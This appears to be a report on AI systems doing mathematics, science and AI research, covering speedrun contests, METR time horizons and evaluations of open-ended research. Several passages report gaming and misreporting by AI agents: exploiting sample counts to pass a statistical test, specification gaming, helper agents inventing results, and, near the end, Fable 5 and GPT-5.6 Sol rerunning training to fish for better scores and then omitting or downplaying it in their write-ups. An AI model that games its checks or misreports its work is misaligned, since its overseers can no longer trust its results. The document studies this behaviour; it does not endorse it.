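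The invariant subspace problem took more careful checking. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, which lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler parts. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by an internal Claude model proving that the answer is no.

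Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition in the formal statement, confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, and passed the proof through three separate checkers. The type of space matters because mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a counterexample in a general Banach space would not have been new. The release credits the argument to the model, while Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. This looks much closer to autonomous work than the Riemann proof, although the credits don't fully record what people told the model.

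Cryptography offers a similar test, since specialists can examine an attack and try it on small keys. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 reduces that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The project took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

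Proof checkers also can't show who came up with an idea. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made with an approach begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both projects relied on Lean. OpenAI then corrected its announcement to acknowledge Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026).

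All mathematicians build on other people's work, so relying on it doesn't make a proof unoriginal. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers made this point about OpenAI's earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model had used difficult mathematics developed by people, but Gowers thought no person should get credit for the solution. A model can also contradict the literature. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that AI found even though, according to an influential 1996 paper, it could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

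The search for elliptic curves of high rank has been less impressive. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A fixed rule turns known solutions in fractions into new ones, and the rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine nevertheless called its report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and nobody has yet shown whether ranks have an upper limit. The searches had a good verifier, since a program can easily confirm that 32 solutions are independent, but they lacked a new idea.

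### Physics on paper and biology in the laboratory

Researchers can do much of theoretical physics, like mathematics, without instruments. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes two results of this kind. In another case, an outsider set the problem publicly beforehand, which prevents a company from announcing only the problems its model happened to solve. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), Matt von Hippel recalls challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his former field. Physicists predict particle collisions using a series of corrections called loops, each far harder to calculate than the last. Von Hippel chose a task where the method was known but the calculation seemed out of reach, because nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea is to find. About a month later, Claude calculated nine loops in a simplified theory.

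Biology has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. Testing a claim about a drug or a gene takes cells, reagents and often months of work, and a treatment that works in a dish may still fail in a patient.

Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), takes a research goal written in plain language. Several agents based on the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in simulated debates and refine the winners. The debates produce an Elo rating for each hypothesis, as in chess. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the system's top-rated answers were right 78% of the time. This is only weak evidence about new hypotheses, which have no answer key.

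Scientists therefore tested some of its proposals in the laboratory. One compound it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Drugs it suggested for liver scarring worked in small lab-grown tissues, though a specialist quoted in New Scientist said they were already well known to reduce scarring. The best-known test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked out how this DNA spreads but had not yet published the explanation. After two days, the system ranked the same explanation first. New Scientist later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the group that contained a large part of the answer. Penadés still valued how the system had combined scattered information.

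Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments and gave Robin the data. After a second round, the best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan. The experiments confirmed its effect in cultured cells, not in patients. Experts also had to write careful prompts to make Robin's data analysis reliable.

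Scientists give Kosmos, a system from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, using a shared record to keep its many agents working towards the goal. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025), independent scientists checked 102 statements from the system's reports and judged 79% accurate. At that rate, a report with twenty statements contains about four errors that the reader has to find. Accuracy was 86% for data analysis and 82% for claims from the literature, but only 58% for conclusions that combined the two, which is where a new discovery would usually appear. Three of the paper's seven featured discoveries reproduced existing human findings that Kosmos had not seen. These are useful checks on the system, but they aren't new laboratory tests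 of its other claims.

The largest search produced the most disputed result. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

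If the two groups worked independently, the overlap in their findings is good evidence that the agents can find what specialists find, although Anthropic was not first. If people pointed the agents in the right direction, the 21 hours don't include an important part of the work. In either case, biologists still did not know in early October what the system does in a living cell.

### Who did what

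| Result | Who chose the question | Who steered | How people checked it | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers | Months of work with an expert |
| Zeros on Riemann's line | Sumner, who had asked for the full hypothesis | Sumner | Anthropic's mathematicians and Lean | 31 million output tokens |
| Invariant subspaces | A decades-old open problem | Unclear | Anthropic's researchers, then three checkers | Unclear |
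| HAWK | A candidate for a US standard | One researcher and Claude | The designers withdrew the scheme | 60 hours, about $100,000 |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | A long-standing record | People, with Elkies's technique | Direct calculation | Unclear |
| AI co-scientist | Scientists | The system, though scientists chose what to test | Cells and lab-grown tissue | Two days for the bacterial question |
| Robin | FutureHouse | Robin, with expert prompts | Cultured cells | About ten weeks |
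| Kosmos | Scientists, who also supplied data | Kosmos, within each run | Scientists rated 102 statements | Up to 12 hours, about $200 a run |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Anthropic | Disputed | Function unknown in early October | 950 agents for 21 hours |

One conclusion is that machines already do original research. A proof that no person had found is original even if it answers an old question, and the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for decades beforehand people had named it as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035, although Mowshowitz cautions that many of them rarely update their predictions. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

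Others think AI systems are strong only where somebody supplies the question and the answer can be checked. Most of the results in the table fit this description. A famous open problem is already precisely stated and generally agreed to be worth solving, so the solver can skip much of the judgement that research usually requires. The table also lists only announced successes, and nobody outside the companies knows how many problems their models tried and failed to solve.

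The two views overlap more than their supporters suggest, because Yudkowsky's prediction is also limited to what can be tested. In the August result on the zeta function, Claude went slightly beyond what the second view describes by recognising that something it had not been asked for was worth reporting. That is one case, though, and a person had chosen the subject.

Results in AI research are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to check than findings in biology. A program can score many of them, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already improves algorithms this way, but agents have done poorly on open-ended machine-learning questions. Feedback is also slower than in mathematics, since a system that can test thousands of proof steps in an afternoon might complete only a handful of training runs in the same time.

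## Research tasks scored automatically

Every training run produces numbers, such as how well the finished model predicts new text or how long it took to train. Researchers have built many tests in which an agent tries to improve one of these numbers without help. The tests use the same loop as Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which the agent keeps a change to the code only if the score improves. Because a program does the scoring, an agent can repeat the loop hundreds of times, and the testers can compare it with other agents or with people.

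### Inside one run

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect entered 18 language models in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the rules. Each agent received a script that takes 3,290 steps to train a GPT model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not seen. (Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.) The agent had to reach the same loss in as few steps as possible. It had eight graphics processors to itself, no internet access, and an instruction never to stop or ask for input.

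To claim a record, the agent had to run its training recipe eight times from fixed random starting points. A program it couldn't alter then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a result that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect made the rules this strict because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

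Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went round the loop like this. The starting script already used Muon, the optimiser from the Berlin study. To even out an adjustment, Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial to its singular values, which measure its size in each direction:

x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

Ideally, every value ends up at 1. Kimi K3 calculated that six rounds with standard coefficients a, b and c left the values between 0.68 and 1.13. It wrote a small program to search for better coefficients. The first attempt returned an invalid number, so Kimi K3 added a limit to stop the values from growing too large. The search then found coefficients that brought every value to between 0.9991 and 1.0009. But when Kimi K3 trained the model with them, the loss rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so it rejected the change.

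Differences this small can also come from chance, so doing well in this contest depends in large part on statistical skill. The rulebook's estimate of the random variation between runs was slightly too large. The agent measured the variation itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and those 62 produced most of the best results. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Claude Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the results worse on their own.

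### What the 153 runs achieved

The best human entry needed 2,600 steps, 690 fewer than the starting script. That record was still awaiting acceptance when Prime Intellect published its results.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps in best run | Share of gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
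| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

These are each model's best results. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Noise may well explain the order of models with similar results, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models is much too large for that.

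The 82% is hard to interpret because the agents and the human contestants worked under different conditions. The humans could read and build on one another's entries, while the agents worked alone and offline, which makes the result more impressive. But the agents started with Muon, one of the most important ideas people had contributed to the speedrun. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar improvements, which resembled techniques in the published literature.

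An earlier contest suggests that access to other people's work can matter a lot. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same problem for two weeks in May and could see existing entries. They made about 10,000 training runs, and both beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps. In August, without that access, GPT-5.5 closed only 8% of the gap, though it also had far less time.

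Progress since 2025 has been fast. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues asked the leading models of 2025 to reproduce improvements people had already made to the speedrun. The models struggled even with detailed hints.

### From RE-Bench to narrower and harder tests

The best-known early comparison with people is RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published in 2024. Human experts and AI agents worked on its seven machine-learning engineering problems under the same time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested code very quickly but gained much less from extra time than the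 experts did.

Fable 5 gained from extra time, saving 280 steps on the first day of its best run and another 284 over the following week. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, and Prime Intellect didn't time human experts on the same task, but the early plateau that held agents back in 2024 is clearly less of a problem for the best models.

Newer tests cover other parts of AI research. According to Kirgis and colleagues' survey of such tests, PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model's answers to questions. MLS-Bench compares an agent's improvements to known machine-learning methods with expert solutions. The agent can edit only a small part of the code, which should make it harder to raise the score by tidying up the rest.

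### Programs that improved AI systems

Agents have also used the loop to improve AI systems that people use, including the agents' own software. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to generate changes to a program, scores every version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AI thus sped up the production of its successor, but a 1% saving is far too small to sustain the feedback loop in the growth models.

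The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It selects versions by their scores on programming tests, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions so it can return to one that looked unpromising at first. Its score on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Since the tests measure programming and the agent improves itself by programming, a better version should also be better at making the next one. But the language model inside the agent and parts of the search procedure stayed the same, so the gains came only from the scaffold, the code around the model. Weco's AIDE2 (2026) similarly improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. It tests each change on separate benchmarks to guard against changes that help with only one task.

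Two projects from 2026 applied the method to AI safety. Wen and colleagues' Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher uses several agents in parallel to find better ways of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents beat a human baseline, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the baseline was limited in scope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, people had already identified and defined these failures, and safety researchers often have to find failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

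### METR's time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a score of 0.7 means little to anyone who doesn't know the task. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where there are no reliable times.
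2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers also look for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task, an 80% chance for a 2-hour task and an 11% chance for a 64-hour task.

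The 8 hours in an 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do a day of an employee's work. The people who set the times were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and somebody who knew the code would often be faster. Real work also tends to be less clearly specified. Even within the test, success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

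### Shorter doublings and wider error bars

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR released a revised version with more tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Some commenters were doubtful because the 80% horizon had not sped up as clearly in the newest models, although the two horizons had previously risen together.

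By then the test was running out of difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, a few unusually long ones determine its result, and the human times for many of those are only estimates. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

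Several critics have examined METR's method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, especially as companies train their models on similar tasks. This is partly right, because the curve turns each additional success on long tasks into a multiple of the previous horizon. But it doesn't determine how quickly new models achieve those successes, and the trend would have flattened if they had stopped improving on long tasks.

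*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a remaining bias that could distort the doubling time too.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that crossed this range would have seemed to improve faster than they did. Above 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty is close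 to the one METR assumes, so the unevenness doesn't account for the more recent gains.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, though both were growing at similar rates.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, for which METR had to estimate how long humans would take. It also includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's own researchers graded. A program can't reliably grade these designs, and a few human judgements give a much less precise trend than hundreds of automatic scores.

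Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the exponential growth continued on automatically scored tasks, but that models did less well on tasks requiring judgement. According to the article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests that the staff's verdict, as reported, is too harsh on the newest models.

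The time horizon is near its limit, so evaluators have to rely more on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of a low-budget nanoGPT speedrun and what Anthropic reported in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely, though not certain, that the model could fully automate AI R&D. The speedrun covers only a small part of AI R&D, so a strong result in it could not show whether the model can automate all of it.

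### "Engineering optimizers"

A final score also gives little information about how an agent reached it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs. The tasks included developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing low-level code for graphics processors. Each task came with a working but poor solution, an expert's solution and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A program scored the agent's solution from 0 to 1 relative to the poor solution and the expert's.

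Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in average score, but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best attempt at every task. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but not consistently. A company that can afford to run an agent several times and keep the best result may therefore get much of the benefit of a stronger model, as long as it can score the results automatically.

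Li and colleagues then split the process into three parts and scored each from the logs. "Solution framing" measures how soon an agent finds a good direction, "execution" measures whether its changes work, and "feedback control" measures whether it keeps its gains and recovers from mistakes. All seven models scored 0.88 to 0.97 on execution but only 0.47 to 0.61 on solution framing. On model development, the category closest to AI research, the agents' code nearly always worked, but they were worst at keeping their improvements. Experience from other tasks helped some models and misled others, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average by 0.093 and lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

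Language-model judges also checked each model's best solution to each task for new methods, and rated only 3 of 252 as novel. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents resemble "engineering optimizers" more than fully autonomous researchers. That description fits the runs well, but the novelty count is weaker evidence than it appears, because most human engineers given a few hours to speed up a program would also use established techniques. A count for people would allow a fairer comparison. The tests ended on 10 July and used models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models soon surpassed.

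Prime Intellect's August results partly answer the second point. Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 and had more than a week to work, but it still produced nothing fundamentally new. A partial exception comes from another contest, in which models train an image classifier as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable repeatedly came up with the idea of starting with small images and enlarging them later. This technique was common in contests with larger images but absent from the public entries in this one. Applying a known idea in a new setting is an ordinary and useful kind of research. However, the title also credits Fable with leading in specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

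### How much a fixed score leaves out

Kirgis and colleagues object that these tests remove the hardest part of research. They argue that an agent can't find a good hypothesis, or learn what evidence would settle a question or when to start again, by improving a score step by step. Somebody has chosen the problem and decided what counts as success before an agent receives one of these tasks.

The reply is that companies make much of their progress by improving on fixed metrics. They want lower loss for the same compute, or faster code that gives the same output, and a program can measure both. METR (2026) points out that Muon was used in the nanoGPT speedrun and later to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large language models. An agent that could reliably make such discoveries would greatly speed up AI research, even if it never chose its own problems.

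People invented Muon in a contest with a fixed score, so such contests leave room for important new ideas. This makes it more significant that 153 agent runs on a closely related task produced none. But the comparison is unequal, since many people worked on the speedrun for much longer than nine days, and most of their records were also small refinements.

Some improvements in these contests may also be useless outside them. Prime Intellect thinks methods from its speedrun may not work in larger models. The contest also fixes the training text, while Patel and Han found that better text had contributed more to training efficiency than better model designs. An agent could therefore win the speedrun without showing that it can improve training text, which may be the more valuable part of the work. Data quality can also be scored automatically, but someone must first choose tests that reflect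 what the company wants from its model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure how much results on fixed-score tasks overstate ability in real work. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of model ability, not from METR's tests.

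The trend would still be relevant if the gap stayed at 33-fold. That is about five doublings, so at one doubling every three and a half months, real work would lag behind the tests by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to a date on METR's chart won't give the date for real research.

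## Tests of invention and research judgement

An agent that can keep lowering a training loss for nine days may still be unable to tell when it has answered a research question. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving agents questions with no fixed score, asking them to match an invention that people had made, or asking them to choose between research plans. The results are mostly poor. The important exception is a test in which the newest models design experiments better than human experts.

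### Shadowing two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote it to grade the result as they would a submission to a top conference. The agent can't find the answer online or in its training data, and the graders have already spent months on the same question. The method also resembles the way many forecasters expect AI to speed up research, with researchers handing over whole projects and judging the results.

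They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The persona study, from Britain's AI Security Institute, was about a language model's persona, the manner and habits it displays. Training a model to be more cheerful, for example, shifts its parameters in a certain direction. The question was whether such directions form a map that researchers can use to locate and control a model's persona. The table study, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models give no sign when their accuracy falls because new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this type of model.

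Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 of model credits, time on graphics processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It had five days, and the team later added a sixth. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The human authors helped set the budgets, which they thought were enough for a substantial answer, but gave no hints about promising approaches.

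| Criterion | Persona study | Table study |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

In the persona study, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "verbose", and its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of such words. The grader, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular.

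In the table study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen's own experience confirmed that the signals the agent tried don't work, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its correct results. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that doesn't use signals from inside the model. On artificial changes to the data, it beat two published methods and scored 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5, but it scored only 0.60 on real changes. Nguyen considered the alarm a copy of earlier work.

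### Five ways of going wrong

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and found five recurring failures.

Both agents misjudged the standard of evidence, treating small, artificial or hand-picked datasets as good enough to settle a question. Their initial ideas were reasonable, and some matched the graders' own early approaches. But the agents started with their most ambitious idea, rejected it after a weak test and moved on to a less ambitious one, repeating this until only the least interesting idea was left.

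**Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. When the reviewer objected to the basic design of a study, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded one after another.

The agent in the table study rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

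**Poor use of time and money.** Both agents spent less than half of their model credits. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how long work takes come from human writing, and so don't account for their ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

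**Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged their instructions early on and later ignored them. In the persona study, the agent set aside about 42 hours to compare three methods. When the first gave some basic positive results after five hours, the agent dropped the other two. A rule in the scaffold was meant to prevent this by forbidding the agent from writing in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

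These failures overlap, and the study's many coauthors disagree about what caused them. Some see a lack of creativity. Others see lock-in, meaning that an agent that has adopted one view of the problem can't take in evidence against it. If lock-in is the cause, it might help to start a fresh agent that hasn't seen the earlier work. The agents could have started such copies at any time, and routinely did so for other purposes, but rarely used them to begin again.

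### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, got reviews by email and produced finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in three times: to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline and to ask for more readable prose.

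Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. When the evidence went against claims that would have been easier to publish, the agents abandoned them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. In the table study, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. One agent did leave a private access token in its code repository.

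Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted the outcome. They knew the full set-up but not the research questions. One of them skipped an open-ended question about how the agent might fail, so some counts are out of eleven.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper rated at least "weak accept" | Median probability of 30% | Two rejections |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
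| Getting stuck in a loop of errors | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | No evidence in the logs |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers broke the page limit |

The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering and about honesty. But the honesty result needs a qualification, because Africa thought the persona agent had made its choices after seeing the results, which a researcher can do without hiding any experiments.

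### What two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may also have been influenced by knowing that an AI system had written the papers, and by having already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained, in a side comment that wouldn't have gone in a normal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the faults they listed, such as circular measurement and an unsupported general conclusion, would count against any paper. The agents' logs and papers are public for one of the two studies, so other specialists can check.

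A fairer comparison would have included a human researcher. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power, and nobody knows what grade a good doctoral student would have received after six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that neither agent used up its budget, and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a convincing reply about resources, but a human researcher would also have had months to notice a bad idea.

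The team also declares a bias, since its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They invited collaborators with other views, but they chose the papers and interpreted the logs themselves. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay that accompanied the study, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the findings tentative and want people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

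To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the table study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for its own models. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which the Opus agents had hardly used. But it still made no new contribution, ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions, and delivered badly formatted figures. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write.

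The published results cover only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have overtaken. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans further runs with Fable 5, Opus 5 and more papers.

### Reinventing a training method

A measured gain leaves less room for argument than a poor grade from two reviewers. In a test that Epoch AI calls InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the agents' gains with that of a human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO before.

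GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of the gain when compared at equal training time, and that improvement seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they ran out of ideas, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Random variation alone can produce a better score this way. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. In the nanoGPT contest, Prime Intellect prevented this by averaging eight runs from fixed starting points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so they were evidently meant to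 get a better score by chance. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

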